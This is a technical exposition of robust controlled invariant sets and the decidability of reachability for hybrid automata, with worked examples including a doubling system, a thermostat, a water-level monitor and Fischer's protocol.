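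If the number of steps $N$ is fixed in advance, a controller starting from $x = 0$ can use $u = 2^{-N}$ at each step, and the state is still just below 1 after $N$ steps. But the first input must be positive, and the state then more than doubles at every step, so it eventually exceeds 1. Here $R^n(X) = [0, 2^{-n})$. The intersection of all these sets is $\{0\}$, while $R^*(X)$ is empty.

The first control has to depend on $N$. For ten steps it must be smaller than $2^{-9}$, for a hundred steps smaller than $2^{-99}$, and no positive number is small enough for every $N$. If the controller may also choose exactly 0, this problem disappears because it can stay at 0 forever. Bertsekas gives a more intricate scalar example that also covers the case where $R^*(X)$ is nonempty but still smaller than the intersection.

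He fixes this with a compactness condition. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a set is *compact* if it is closed and bounded, and a shrinking sequence of nonempty compact sets always has a point in common. For a state that lies in every $R^n(X)$, each $n$ has a set of controls that keep the next state in $R^{n-1}(X)$ under every disturbance. If these sets of controls are compact, some control belongs to all of them and keeps the next state in the intersection of the $R^n(X)$. That intersection is then controlled invariant and equals $R^*(X)$.

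The condition holds if $X$, $U$ and $W$ are compact, the dynamics are continuous and the disturbance is additive. Under the same assumptions, $R^n(X)$ gets arbitrarily close to $R^*(X)$ as $n$ grows, and if $R^*(X)$ is empty, then $R^n(X)$ is empty for some finite $n$. With finitely many states and controls, the sequence stops changing after finitely many steps.

### How large a disturbance the controller can withstand

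Now go back to $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k + w_k$ with $|u_k| \le 1$, and let $d$ be the largest push in either direction. The region is $|x| \le 1$. If $h_n$ is the half-width of $R^n(X)$, then

$$h_{n+1} = \frac{h_n + 1 - d}{2} \qquad \text{as long as } h_n \ge d,$$

and therefore $h_n = (1-d) + d/2^n$. The distance to $1-d$ halves at every step. For $d = 0.5$ this gives the half-widths 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 from before, and they go on shrinking towards 0.5.

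The condition $h_n \ge d$ must hold for every $n$, so the limit $1 - d$ must be at least $d$. The safe set is therefore nonempty exactly when $d \le 0.5$, in which case it is $|x| \le 1-d$. At $d = 0.5$ the controller has only one choice, $u = -2x$, which aims at zero, and the next push then carries the state at most 0.5 away. At $d = 0.4$ the set is $|x| \le 0.6$. The controller may then choose any $u$ from −0.2 to 0.2 when $x = 0$, but it must still apply −1 when $x = 0.6$.

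For $d$ just above 0.5, the guarantee eventually fails, but it can hold for several steps first. With pushes of up to 0.51, the controller can guarantee safety for five steps but not six, and with pushes of up to 0.501, for eight but not nine. Someone who computed only the first few sets could easily wrongly conclude that either system is safe forever.

A wider region doesn't help. If the state may go as far as 100 from zero, it takes longer to leave, but the largest tolerable push is still 0.5. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive a general version of this threshold. Suppose the dynamics of a linear system stretch some direction by a factor $\lambda \ge 1$ per step. If the region is large enough compared with the control, no controlled invariant set exists inside it once

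$$\text{reach of the disturbance} > \frac{\text{reach of the control}}{\lambda},$$

with both measured in that direction. The doubling system has $\lambda = 2$ and a control of at most 1, which gives 0.5 again. The size of the region drops out for unstable directions, but it enters the formula for stable ones, where $\lambda < 1$. In general the inequality is sufficient for failure and not necessary, so a disturbance below the threshold may still be too large.

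Trodden and colleagues are motivated partly by a practical need, since a designer has to know how strong an actuator must be, and partly by security. An attacker who sees each control and cancels it needs a push as strong as the control, which would be 1 in the doubling system. But any push above 0.5 is enough there, because the dynamics double each push before the controller can respond.

### Computing with polyhedra

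In one dimension a set is an interval and the arithmetic is easy. For linear systems in more dimensions, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + Gw_k$, Bertsekas and Rhodes describe polyhedra by their *support functions*. The support function of a set $P$ gives how far $P$ extends in a direction $q$:

$$\sigma(q \mid P) = \max_{x \in P}\, q^\top x.$$

For the square with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, the support function is 1 in the direction $(1,0)$ and 2 in the direction $(1,1)$. A polyhedron $P$ whose faces point in the directions $e_1, \dots, e_m$ is the set of points $x$ with $e_i^\top x \le \sigma(e_i \mid P)$ for every $i$, so a program only has to store the directions and one number for each. Later tools for nonlinear systems also use support functions.

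The effective target set, at which the controller has to aim, comes from a subtraction. If $X$ is the set to be in at the next step, it is

$$E = \{\, z : e_i^\top z \le \sigma(e_i \mid X) - \sigma(G^\top e_i \mid W), \ \ i = 1, \dots, m \,\}.$$

Each face moves inward by the greatest distance the disturbance can push the state across it. The result is exact even if $W$ is not a polyhedron. The remaining steps are to find the states from which some permitted control leads into $E$ and intersect them with $X$.

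Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, work through an example in the plane. Writing $(x, y)$ for the state, the system is

$$x' = y + w, \qquad y' = x + y + u + w, \qquad |u| \le 100, \quad |w| \le 1,$$

and the region is the triangle given by $x + y \le 100$, $3x - y \ge 50$ and $y \ge 26$. A push of 1 changes $x+y$ and $3x-y$ by 2 and $y$ by 1. The controller must therefore aim for $x' + y' \le 98$, $3x' - y' \ge 52$ and $y' \ge 27$. It can put $y'$ where it likes, since the limit on $u$ is generous enough not to matter here, but the next $x'$ is fixed by the present $y$. A suitable $y'$ of at least 27 exists only if $3y - 27 \ge 52$, which means $y \ge 26\tfrac{1}{3}$.

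This new face makes the old one, $y \ge 26$, redundant. In larger problems a program finds redundant faces by linear programming. It maximises $e_i^\top x$ subject to all the other inequalities, and drops face $i$ if the maximum stays within the bound. Repeating the whole step raises the lower limit on $y$ to about 26.44, then 26.48, and so on. Each repetition divides the gap to 26.5 by three, so $R^*(X)$ is the triangle with $y \ge 26.5$, but no finite number of steps produces it.

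The triangle keeps three faces throughout the recursion. More often, the number of faces grows as the recursion goes backward, and Bertsekas and Rhodes warn that this may require a lot of storage in high dimensions. In the worst case, the number of faces grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Their method for the controller's half of the step also has a flaw. They compute it as a sum of two sets, $E$ and the set of effects $-Bu$ that the control can have, and rely on a lemma that the sum has no face directions beyond those of the two sets. The lemma holds in the plane but not in three dimensions. For example, add the octahedron $|x|+|y|+|z| \le 1$ to the vertical line segment described by $x = 0$, $y = 0$ and $|z| \le 1$. Every point of the sum has $|x|+|y| \le 1$, but the point $(1,1,0)$, which is outside the sum, satisfies all the inequalities that the lemma gives. The computed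 set is then too large, which is unsafe because it may include states from which the controller has no guarantee. Rungger and Tabuada avoid the problem by writing the inequalities for the state and the control together and then projecting the resulting polyhedron onto the state.

### When to stop

If two successive sets are equal, the computation has found $R^*(X)$ and can stop. In the doubling example and in the triangle, that never happens, and the controller may be unable to keep the state inside an intermediate set. In the doubling example with pushes of up to 0.5, the set for three steps has half-width 0.5625. From its edge, the controller can at best aim for 0.125, and a full push then takes the state to 0.625, outside the set.

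Rungger and Tabuada give two ways to avoid this problem. One computes a slightly smaller set by assuming a disturbance larger than the real one by a margin $\rho$ in every direction. It stops when the latest set $R_{i+1}$ is within $\rho$ of the previous set $R_i$. From any state in $R_{i+1}$, some control then keeps the next state in $R_i$, at least $\rho$ from its boundary, under the real disturbance. If the sets are convex, the next state is also in $R_{i+1}$, so $R_{i+1}$ is controlled invariant.

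For the doubling system with $d = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the half-widths are 1, 0.775, 0.663, 0.606 and 0.578. The last two differ by less than 0.05, so the computation stops with $|x| \le 0.578$, which is slightly smaller than the exact set $|x| \le 0.6$. With $d = 0.5$, the same margin produces the empty set, although $|x| \le 0.5$ is controlled invariant, because the margin increases the disturbance beyond the largest one the controller can withstand.

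The other way keeps the real disturbance and relaxes the limits. The controller may let the state and the control exceed their bounds by a small amount $\delta$, which the user can make as small as desired by running more steps. The algorithm either returns the empty set, in which case no control law can enforce the original limits, or finds a set in which a controller can keep the state under the relaxed limits. For the triangle, $\delta$ falls to about 0.03 after a handful of steps. Whether a violation of 0.03 is harmless depends on the system and on whether the original limits already included some slack.

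Without disturbance, one can also work from the inside out, starting with the single point zero and adding the states from which the controller can reach it in 1, 2, 3 and more steps. For the doubling system, the half-widths are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. Each of these sets is controlled invariant, so the user can stop the computation after any step.

Rungger and Tabuada tried the method with relaxed limits on a rotorcraft model with two position and two velocity variables, up to ten obstacles, and disturbances of up to 20 percent of the maximum acceleration. The obstacles make the region non-convex, so a program has to store it as a union of polyhedra. The number of inequalities didn't grow exponentially in these tests, and all the runs finished on a single processor core. This is encouraging for four variables, but growth is still exponential in the worst case.

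### Ellipsoids and linear control laws

An ellipsoid centred at zero takes $n(n+1)/2$ numbers in $n$ dimensions, however many steps the recursion has taken. Suppose the set to reach is $x^\top K x \le 1$, the controls satisfy $u^\top R u \le 1$ and the disturbances $w^\top Q w \le 1$, where $R$ is now a matrix and no longer the operator. One step of the ellipsoidal algorithm of Bertsekas and Rhodes is then

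$$F^{-1} = (1-\beta)\left(K^{-1} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, G Q^{-1} G^\top\right),$$
$$K_{\text{prev}} = A^\top \left(F^{-1} + B R^{-1} B^\top\right)^{-1} A + \Psi.$$

The first line shrinks the ellipsoid to allow for the disturbance and gives an ellipsoid $z^\top F z \le 1$ inside the effective target set. The designer chooses the number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If no choice makes $F$ positive definite, the algorithm breaks down. The second line widens the result by what the control can do and carries it back through the dynamics, and the matrix $\Psi$ accounts for the intersection with the prescribed set. This is a *Riccati equation*, the kind that also gives the optimal control of a linear system with quadratic costs. The matching control law is linear:

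$$u = -(R + B^\top F B)^{-1} B^\top F A\, x.$$

The controller may also use a dead zone and do nothing whenever $Ax$ is already inside the ellipsoid of $F$.

For an unlimited horizon, one repeats the step until $K$ stops changing. The ellipsoid is then controlled invariant, and the control law no longer depends on time. Bertsekas showed in 1972 that, without disturbances, this law also brings the state back to zero. A suitable ellipsoid exists if some linear feedback can stabilise the system, the control is strong enough and $\Psi$ is small enough.

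The doubling system shows what this convenience costs. Let $h$ be the half-width of the set and $e$ that of the effective target, so $K = 1/h^2$ and $F = 1/e^2$. The best $\beta$ gives $e = h - d$, which is exact. The loss comes from the second line. The controller really has to satisfy two separate conditions, $|u| \le 1$ and $|2x + u| \le e$, and it may go to the limit in both at once. The ellipsoidal rule combines them into one:

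$$u^2 + \frac{(2x+u)^2}{e^2} \le 1.$$

With $\Psi$ close to zero, the set one step back then has half-width $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1+e^2}$ instead of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+e)$. For $d = 0.4$, a set that reproduces itself must satisfy $4h^2 = 1 + (h-0.4)^2$, or

$$3h^2 + 0.8h - 1.16 = 0,$$

which gives $h \approx 0.503$. The exact value is 0.6.

| Largest push | Exact half-width | Ellipsoidal half-width, at best |
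|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.577 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.526 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.503 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

If $\Psi$ represents the prescribed interval $|x| \le 1$, as in the 1971 algorithm, the value for $d = 0.4$ drops further, to about 0.45.

This loss arises because the ellipsoidal condition fails to certify a linear law that works. For $d = 0.4$, the law $u = -\tfrac{5}{3}x$ keeps the state in the exact set from every starting point in it. From 0.6, the law alone would move the state to 0.2, and the worst push brings it back to 0.6. The shape plays no part here, because in one dimension every interval centred at zero is an ellipsoid. In more dimensions the exact sets are usually not ellipsoids, which causes a further loss.

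Bertsekas and Rhodes called the procedure "not entirely satisfying" and found it difficult to estimate how good the approximation is. They thought the simple control laws might still make it useful in practice, and asked for more research and simulations.

A later method, from Kurzhanski and Varaiya's *Reachability Under State Constraints* (2002), encloses the reach set of a linear system in many ellipsoids instead of one. Each ellipsoid touches the true set along a curve, and together the curves cover the whole surface, so the ellipsoids' intersection is exactly the reach set. Each ellipsoid follows from explicit differential equations, but if the state is constrained, the program also has to solve an optimisation problem as it goes along. The method removes the doubt about how well ellipsoids can approximate a set, but it deals with forward sets in continuous time without an opponent, so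 it doesn't supply a better linear law for the 1971 problem.

### Viability, and invariance without a controller

Jean-Pierre Aubin's *viability theory*, a related theory in continuous time, describes a system by the set $F(x)$ of velocities available at each state $x$. In *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem*, Aubin (1987) says that a region has the *viability property* if from every state in it at least one trajectory stays inside, and the *invariance property* if all trajectories do.

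In continuous time there is no next state to check, so we check the velocities at the boundary instead. By a theorem of Haddad, a closed region has the viability property exactly when each of its points has an available velocity that doesn't point out of the region. (The theorem needs some regularity, for example that each $F(x)$ is compact and convex and that $F$ doesn't jump or grow too fast.) For $\dot x = x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$, the available velocities at $x = 1$ run from 0 to 2. A velocity of 0 keeps the state where it is, so the interval from −1 to 1 passes. At $x = 1.1$ the velocities run from 0.1 to 2.1 and all point outward, so the interval from −1.1 to 1.1 fails.

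Aubin extends the viability property to tubes, which are regions that change over time, and shows that any limit a viable tube approaches over time also has the property. This resembles the convergence of $R^n(X)$ to $R^*(X)$ and needs similar compactness assumptions. Viability in this sense involves only one player, with no opponent. When there is an opponent, the largest region the player can stay in is called the *discriminating kernel*, which Rungger and Tabuada list as a synonym for Bertsekas's set.

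Aubin's invariance property corresponds to the case where the control law is already fixed and disturbances are the only remaining inputs. Control engineers call sets with this property *positively invariant*. They are easier to compute because there is no control to choose. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) lists extensions to polynomial systems, switching systems and systems with time delays. It also notes that researchers have mostly treated added disturbances separately from uncertainty about the matrix $A$.

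For nonlinear systems with a control to choose, *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) studies how to find the largest controlled invariant set within a union of boxes, to a guaranteed precision. Near the boundary, deciding whether a state belongs to the set can require unlimited numerical precision. The paper therefore defines a stricter property, under which some control must bring the next state at least a distance $r$ inside the boundary. The doubling system with pushes of up to 0.5 could not meet this requirement, because from the edge of its set the worst push leads back to the edge.

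## Hybrid automata and what can be decided about them

Each system so far follows one rule of motion, but a room with a thermostat follows two, since it cools while the heater is off and warms while the heater is on. Computer scientists model such systems as *hybrid automata*, which Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues introduced in *Hybrid Automata* (1993) and which Alur and eight co-authors developed further in a 1995 paper. When the model doesn't specify something, such as the exact moment of a switch, verification has to cover every possibility.

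### The parts of the model

A hybrid automaton has six parts:

- a finite set of *locations*, such as "heater off" and "heater on";
- a finite set of real-valued *variables*, such as the temperature;
- a set of *labels*, which are names that let several automata jump together;
- a finite set of *transitions*, which are instantaneous jumps between locations. Each has a label and a relation between the variables' values before and after the jump, usually a condition (the *guard*) and a list of new values;
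- for each location, a set of *activities*, the functions of time that the variables may follow there;
- for each location, a *location invariant*, a condition that must hold for as long as the system stays there.

A state consists of a location and a value for every variable. The temperature alone isn't a state of the thermostat, because at 20 degrees the room may be warming or cooling. Alur and colleagues give the thermostat two locations:

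$$\text{off: } \ \dot x = -Kx, \quad x \ge m \qquad\qquad \text{on: } \ \dot x = K(h - x), \quad x \le M.$$

Here $x$ is the temperature relative to the outside, $K$ depends on the room and $h$ on the power of the heater. The inequalities are the location invariants. The heater turns on when $x = m$ and off when $x = M$. With $K = 0.1$ per hour, $h = 30$, $m = 18$ and $M = 22$, the room cools from 22 to 18 degrees in about two hours and warms back up to 22 in about four.

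A guard only permits a jump, while the location invariant can force one, because time cannot pass beyond the point where the invariant would become false. In the thermostat, the guard first permits the jump at the same temperature where the invariant forces it, so the heater turns on at exactly 18 degrees. If the guard were $x \le 19$ instead, the heater could turn on at any temperature from 19 down to 18, and a proof of safety would have to cover all of them.

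### Runs, and runs that stop time

A *run* alternates between letting time pass and jumping. If the system enters location $\ell_i$ with values $v_i$ and stays for a duration $t_i$, its variables follow some activity $f_i$ of that location, with

$$f_i(0) = v_i, \qquad f_i(t) \in \mathrm{Inv}(\ell_i) \ \text{ for } 0 \le t \le t_i,$$

and a transition must then lead from $(\ell_i, f_i(t_i))$ to the next state. Durations may be zero, so several jumps can happen at the same instant.

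The definition also allows infinitely many jumps in a finite time. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) uses a bouncing ball with air resistance as an example. Without air resistance, if gravity is 10 metres per second squared and each bounce halves the ball's speed, a ball dropped from 5 metres falls for 1 second, then spends 1 second in the air after the first bounce, half a second after the second, a quarter after the third, and so on. These times add up to 3 seconds, and no run of the model gets past that point. A real ball comes to rest, but the model has no location for a ball at rest.

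This can make a system look safer than it is. If a door closes on the ball after 5 seconds, the model has no run in which the door hits the ball, because none of its runs last 5 seconds. Alur and colleagues call a system *nonzeno* if every finite run can be continued so that its durations add up to infinity. The thermostat is nonzeno because it can always go through another six-hour cycle.

### Putting automata together

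Large systems are easier to model in parts. In the *parallel composition* of two hybrid automata, a location is a pair of locations, one from each. The variables must satisfy both location invariants and follow an activity that both locations allow. If a transition has a label that the two automata share, they both jump at once. Otherwise one jumps while the other *stutters*, which means that it stays in its location and keeps its own variables as they are. (The journal text requires a stutter to keep *all* variables as they are, so neither automaton could change a variable when it jumps alone. The version on the authors' website corrects this.)

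One of their examples is Fischer's protocol, which prevents two computer processes from using the same resource at the same time. The processes share a variable $k$. Each process waits until $k = 0$, writes its own number into $k$, waits again, and uses the resource only if $k$ still contains its number. Writing takes at most $a$ time units and the second wait lasts at least $b$. Each process has its own clock and four locations, so the composition has sixteen pairs of locations. If the clocks run at the same rate, the protocol works exactly when $a < b$, because a process then checks $k$ only after any competing write has finished.

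Every run of the composition, restricted to one part's locations, is also a run of that part. A safety property that holds for one part alone therefore still holds when other parts are added. The converse fails, since the composition may be safe only because one part stops another from reaching an unsafe state.

### The water-level monitor

In a *linear hybrid automaton*, every variable changes at a constant rate in each location, and all guards, location invariants and new values are linear in the variables. The thermostat is not a linear hybrid automaton because its temperature follows exponential curves, even though its differential equations are linear in the usual sense.

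The standard example is a monitor that should keep the water in a tank between 1 and 12 inches. The level $y$ rises by 1 inch per second while the pump is on and falls by 2 while it is off. The pump takes 2 seconds to respond to a signal, so the monitor sends the signals early, at 10 inches when the water is rising and at 5 when it is falling. A clock $x$ measures the delay.

| Location | Rate of $y$ | Jumps when | Duration | Level |
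|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: pump on | +1 | $y = 10$, resetting $x$ to 0 | 9 s | 1 to 10 |
| 1: pump on, "off" signal sent | +1 | $x = 2$ | 2 s | 10 to 12 |
| 2: pump off | −2 | $y = 5$, resetting $x$ to 0 | 3.5 s | 12 to 5 |
| 3: pump off, "on" signal sent | −2 | $x = 2$ | 2 s | 5 to 1 |

After 16.5 seconds, the monitor is back in location 0 with the water at 1 inch, and the cycle repeats. To cover every starting level from 1 to 10 inches in location 0, we need one condition per location:

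$$\text{0: } 1 \le y \le 10, \qquad \text{1: } y = 10 + x, \ 0 \le x \le 2, \qquad \text{2: } 5 \le y \le 12, \qquad \text{3: } y = 5 - 2x, \ 0 \le x \le 2.$$

The starting states satisfy the condition for location 0. A location's condition remains true while the monitor stays there, and each jump leads to a state that satisfies the next location's condition. So every reachable state satisfies one of the four conditions, each of which implies that $y$ is between 1 and 12.

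The requirement $1 \le y \le 12$ is invariant exactly when no state that violates it is reachable. Adding a clock turns many requirements about time into reachability questions too. To check that the pump never runs for more than 11 seconds at a stretch, we can add a clock $z$ that resets on entering location 0 and ask whether a state in location 0 or 1 with $z > 11$ is reachable. But only an infinite run can violate a requirement such as "the pump always starts again eventually", so checking it takes a more general method.

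The monitor has no safety margin. If the pump took 2.1 seconds to respond, the water would rise to 12.1 inches and fall to 0.8.

### Systems with finitely many distinguishable states

Reachability is *decidable* for a class of systems if a single algorithm stops with the right answer for every system in the class. An algorithm can search all the states of a finite system, but a system with even one real-valued variable has infinitely many states.

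In a *timed automaton*, every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1, and a transition can reset it to zero. Conditions compare clocks, or differences between clocks, with whole numbers. Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed that the exact clock values therefore mostly don't matter. For example, clocks at 0.3 and 0.6 are equivalent to clocks at 0.2 and 0.9, because in both cases the second clock will reach 1 first. At 0.6 and 0.3, the first clock will reach 1 first, which may enable a different transition. It is enough to record the whole part of each clock, whether it has a fractional part, and the order of the fractional parts. Once a clock exceeds the largest constant in the automaton, even its whole part no longer matters.

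This leaves finitely many classes of states, although their number grows roughly like $n!\,K^n$ for $n$ clocks and a largest constant $K$. Five clocks and a constant of 10 give about 12 million classes per location. A search can follow one path at a time and store only the current class, so the problem needs only polynomial memory. It is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for all cases.

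Alur and colleagues extend this to clocks with different rates. Theorem 3.1 of their 1995 paper covers *simple multirate timed systems*, in which each clock has its own constant rate and conditions compare clocks only with constants. The proof divides each clock's value by its rate and rescales the conditions to match, which turns the system into a timed automaton. For a clock that runs at rate 3, the condition $x \le 6$ becomes $x \le 2$.

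Fischer's protocol with $a = 20$ and $b = 21$ is safe when the clocks agree, but becomes unsafe if the second process's clock runs 10 percent fast. In common units, the first process may take up to 220 to write, while the second waits 210. The second process can therefore check $k$ and start using the resource before the first has finished writing. When the first process later finds its own number in $k$, it starts using the resource too. The algorithm for timed automata would find this error.

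### Storing a number in a clock

The change of units fails if conditions compare clocks that run at different rates. If $x$ runs at rate 3 and $y$ at rate 2, the condition $x = y$ becomes $3x = 2y$ in the new units, which a timed automaton cannot express. Two rates are then enough to make reachability undecidable (Theorem 3.2).

The proof uses *two-counter machines*, which are programs with two counters that can each hold any whole number from 0 up. They can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero. These operations are enough to carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for all such machines whether they halt. Alur and colleagues build a hybrid automaton that imitates such a machine, one step per time unit. If a counter holds $n$ at time $i$, a clock $x$ reads $1/2^n$ at that time.

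To add 1 to the counter, the automaton must halve the clock's value. Suppose $n = 2$, so $x$ reads 0.25 at time $i$.

1. At time $i + 0.75$, $x$ reaches 1. The automaton resets another clock $z$, which will read 0.25 at time $i+1$.
2. At some later moment before $i+1$, it resets $x$ together with a clock $z'$ that runs at rate 2. The model leaves this moment open.
3. At time $i+1$, it continues only if $z = z'$.

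If the reset in step 2 happens at $i + 0.875$, then at time $i+1$ $z'$ is 0.25 and passes the test, while $x$ is 0.125, which is $1/2^3$. If the reset happens at $i + 0.9$, then $z'$ is 0.2 and the run gets stuck. So only runs that halve the value exactly can continue. Subtraction works similarly. The location records the current line of the program. The automaton can reach the location for "halt" exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for reachability would solve the halting problem.

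A clock that can pause is as powerful as a clock with a different rate. By Theorem 3.3, which Alur and colleagues take from earlier work, reachability is undecidable for systems with *stopwatches*, clocks that the system can stop and restart, even if conditions compare them only with constants. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, showed that a single stopwatch is enough to make reachability undecidable. Their construction works in rounds of, say, 4 seconds, and every ordinary clock returns to zero when it reaches 4. A clock $c$ that reads 0.5 at the start of a round therefore reads 0.5 again at the end, unless something else resets it.

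To double $c$, the automaton starts the stopwatch from zero when $c$ returns to zero, 3.5 seconds into the round, so the stopwatch reads 0.5 at the end of the round. In the next round, the automaton pauses the stopwatch until $c$ returns to zero, then runs it for the remaining half second, so it ends at 1. In the third round, the automaton resets $c$ when the stopwatch reaches 4, after 3 seconds, so $c$ ends the round at 1. To halve a value, the automaton guesses the result, doubles the guess, and checks that the doubled guess returns to zero at the same moment as the original value.

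Reachability may be undecidable for a class of systems, but it can still be easy to decide for individual members. Henzinger and colleagues prove that it is undecidable for automata with several clocks and one variable that switches between two different rates, whatever those rates are. The water-level monitor combines a clock with a variable that switches between rates 1 and −2, but a few lines of arithmetic were enough to settle the question for it.

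### Uncertain rates

In practice, rates are rarely known exactly. Henzinger and colleagues study *rectangular automata*, in which each variable's rate may vary freely within an interval. For example, the water level in a tank may rise at any rate from 1 to 3 centimetres per second. Guards, location invariants and the new values assigned during transitions also restrict each variable separately to an interval.

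Reachability for these automata is decidable if they are also *initialized*. This means that whenever a jump changes a variable's interval of rates, it gives the variable a new value from a fixed interval, regardless of its old value.

The proof replaces each variable with two, one for the lowest value it can have and one for the highest. If the water starts at 10 centimetres, the bounds after 2 seconds are 12 and 16. If the system then makes a jump that requires the level to be at most 15, the upper bound drops to 15. Each bound moves at a constant rate, so rescaling turns it into a clock or, if its rate is sometimes zero, into a stopwatch. The stopwatches can be eliminated because a stopped variable in an initialized automaton can hold only one of finitely many values, which the location can record. The result is a timed automaton with about twice as many variables.

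Both conditions are necessary. Without initialization, even a single stopwatch makes the problem undecidable. If guards may compare variables with each other, a single variable with a constant rate other than 1 also makes it undecidable.

### Curved trajectories

*O-Minimal Hybrid Systems* (Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry, 2000) allows much richer motion within a location but restricts jumps more. Each jump must reset all the continuous variables to values that don't depend on the old ones. The motion and all the conditions must be definable in an *o-minimal* theory, a mathematical language in which every definable set of real numbers is a finite collection of points and intervals. Polynomials and exponentials are definable in such theories, but the sine function on the whole real line isn't, because it is zero at infinitely many separate points.

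Lafferriere and colleagues prove that these systems always have a *finite bisimulation*, a division of the states into finitely many classes such that, if one state in a class can move into another class, so can every other state in it. One can then answer reachability questions about the classes instead of the states.

The proof in *On the expressiveness and decidability of o-minimal hybrid systems* (Brihaye and Michaux, 2005) shows where the finiteness comes from. Suppose the guards and other conditions divide the space into regions A and B. A trajectory that starts in A, crosses B and returns to A corresponds to the word ABA. O-minimality puts a limit on how often any trajectory can change regions, so there are only finitely many words. If every point has a single word that describes its past and future, a point's class is given by its word and the point's position in that word.

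The thermostat can be made to satisfy the reset condition, even though its temperature carries over from one location to the next. The heater turns on only at exactly 18 degrees, so adding the instruction "set $x$ to 18" doesn't change the behavior. This trick doesn't work directly for the water-level monitor. The pump turns off when the clock reads 2, whatever the water level, so the guard doesn't determine $y$.

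A finite bisimulation yields an algorithm only if its classes can be computed. For polynomials, a classical procedure by Alfred Tarski makes this possible. For exponentials, Brihaye and Michaux show that decidability depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory. *Verification of Bounded Discrete Horizon Hybrid Automata* replaces the strict rule about resets with a limit on the number of jumps. Finite bisimulations also exist under this limit, and an algorithm can construct them if the underlying theory is decidable.

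### Does undecidability require infinite precision?

The counter-machine proofs require clocks more precise than anyone could build. To distinguish a counter value of 50 from 51, the automaton has to detect a difference of about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ time units. Henzinger and colleagues note that the encoding uses the density of the real numbers, not their infinite extent. All the clocks stay below a fixed bound, and ever smaller differences between values carry the information. Any noise would destroy this information, so one might expect the problem to become decidable for realistic systems.

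Fränzle (1999) took this view in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, which gives a method for proving the safety of linear and polynomial hybrid systems. The method can fail only when safety depends on the complete absence of noise, and he regarded those cases as practically uninteresting. The water-level monitor is one of them, since it would overstep its limits if the pump responded a moment late. The failure matters little here, because an engineer would want to know that such a small delay makes the system unsafe.

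But noise doesn't always restore decidability. In *Robust undecidability of timed and hybrid systems*, Henzinger and Raskin (2000) show that it doesn't for "fuzzy" models, in which the system cannot distinguish between sufficiently similar trajectories. There had been hope that it would, because earlier undecidability proofs encoded each computation in a single trajectory, but Henzinger and Raskin sharpened those proofs to cover fuzzy models. For rectangular automata, even whether any accepted behaviour exists remains undecidable.

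Gao and colleagues change the question instead of the model. They write "the system can reach an unsafe state" as a formula and choose a small positive number $\delta$. They then weaken every inequality in the formula by $\delta$, so that $t \ge 0$ becomes $t \ge -\delta$. Their algorithm returns one of two answers:

- *safe*: the original formula is false, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state within the given limits on time and jumps;
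- *δ-unsafe*: the weakened formula is true, so some change of at most $\delta$ in the conditions would make an unsafe state reachable.

If both are true, either answer counts as correct. This overlap makes the problem decidable. No numerical calculation can determine in general whether a number $t$ is exactly zero or slightly below. But suppose a computer calculates $t$ with an error smaller than $\delta/2$. If the computed value is at least $-\delta/2$, then $t$ is above $-\delta$ and the weakened condition holds. If it is lower, then $t$ is negative and the original condition is false. Gao and colleagues extend this to all formulas whose variables have bounded ranges and whose functions a computer can approximate to any precision. These functions include trigonometric functions and the solutions of most differential equations that engineers use.

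For the water-level monitor, both answers are correct however small $\delta$ is, because the water reaches exactly 12 inches and the weakened unsafe region begins just below that. Suppose instead that the water starts at 2 inches and the monitor sends its signals at 9 and 6. The level then stays between 2 and 11, and with $\delta = 0.01$, "safe" is the only correct answer. The errors are one-sided, like those of an over-approximation. Rungger and Tabuada similarly allowed small violations of the limits when computing controlled invariant sets.

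Gao and colleagues argue that one should treat a $\delta$-unsafe system as unsafe, since small physical disturbances are unavoidable. This is reasonable if $\delta$ resembles the disturbances that occur, but the method does not ensure this. It applies the same $\delta$ to a length, a speed and a duration. The effect also depends on how one writes the formula, since weakening $1000x \ge 0$ by $\delta$ moves the boundary only a thousandth as far as weakening $x \ge 0$.

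Their tool, dReach, checked strongly nonlinear models from robotics and biomedicine. *Towards Personalized Prostate Cancer Therapy Using Delta-Reachability Analysis* (2014) used the approach to look for suitable parameter values in a hybrid model of how the disease progresses.

The theorem doesn't contradict the undecidability results, partly because it limits the number of jumps. A counter machine may run for any number of steps before it halts, so an automaton that simulates it needs an unlimited number of jumps. For linear hybrid automata, limiting the jumps makes the problem decidable even without $\delta$, because a program can compute exactly which states the system can reach in a given number of jumps. Without the limit, the program can still compute these states one jump at a time, but it may never finish. The weakening by $\delta$ matters for nonlinear motion, where exact computation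 is usually impossible.

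## The procedures that compute reachable states of a hybrid automaton

A program can compute the reachable states of a linear hybrid automaton exactly, one jump at a time. Alur and colleagues built several verification procedures on this. Each stores a set of states as a union of polyhedra for each location. The procedures differ in where they start and in how they handle a computation that doesn't terminate on its own.

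The example of a leaking gas burner shows how most of these procedures work. The burner's operators detect and stop every leak within 1 second, and no new leak starts for 30 seconds after that. The requirement is that in any period of 60 seconds or more, the burner leaks for at most one twentieth of the time.

The automaton has two locations, "leaking" and "sealed", and three variables. The clock $x$ measures the time since the last jump, $y$ measures the total time, and the stopwatch $z$ runs only during leaks, so it gives the total leakage. The system starts at the beginning of a leak with all three at zero. Among periods of the same length, one that begins with a fresh leak can contain the most leakage, so it is enough to prove that

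$$y \ge 60 \ \Rightarrow\ 20z \le y.$$

### Forward from the initial states

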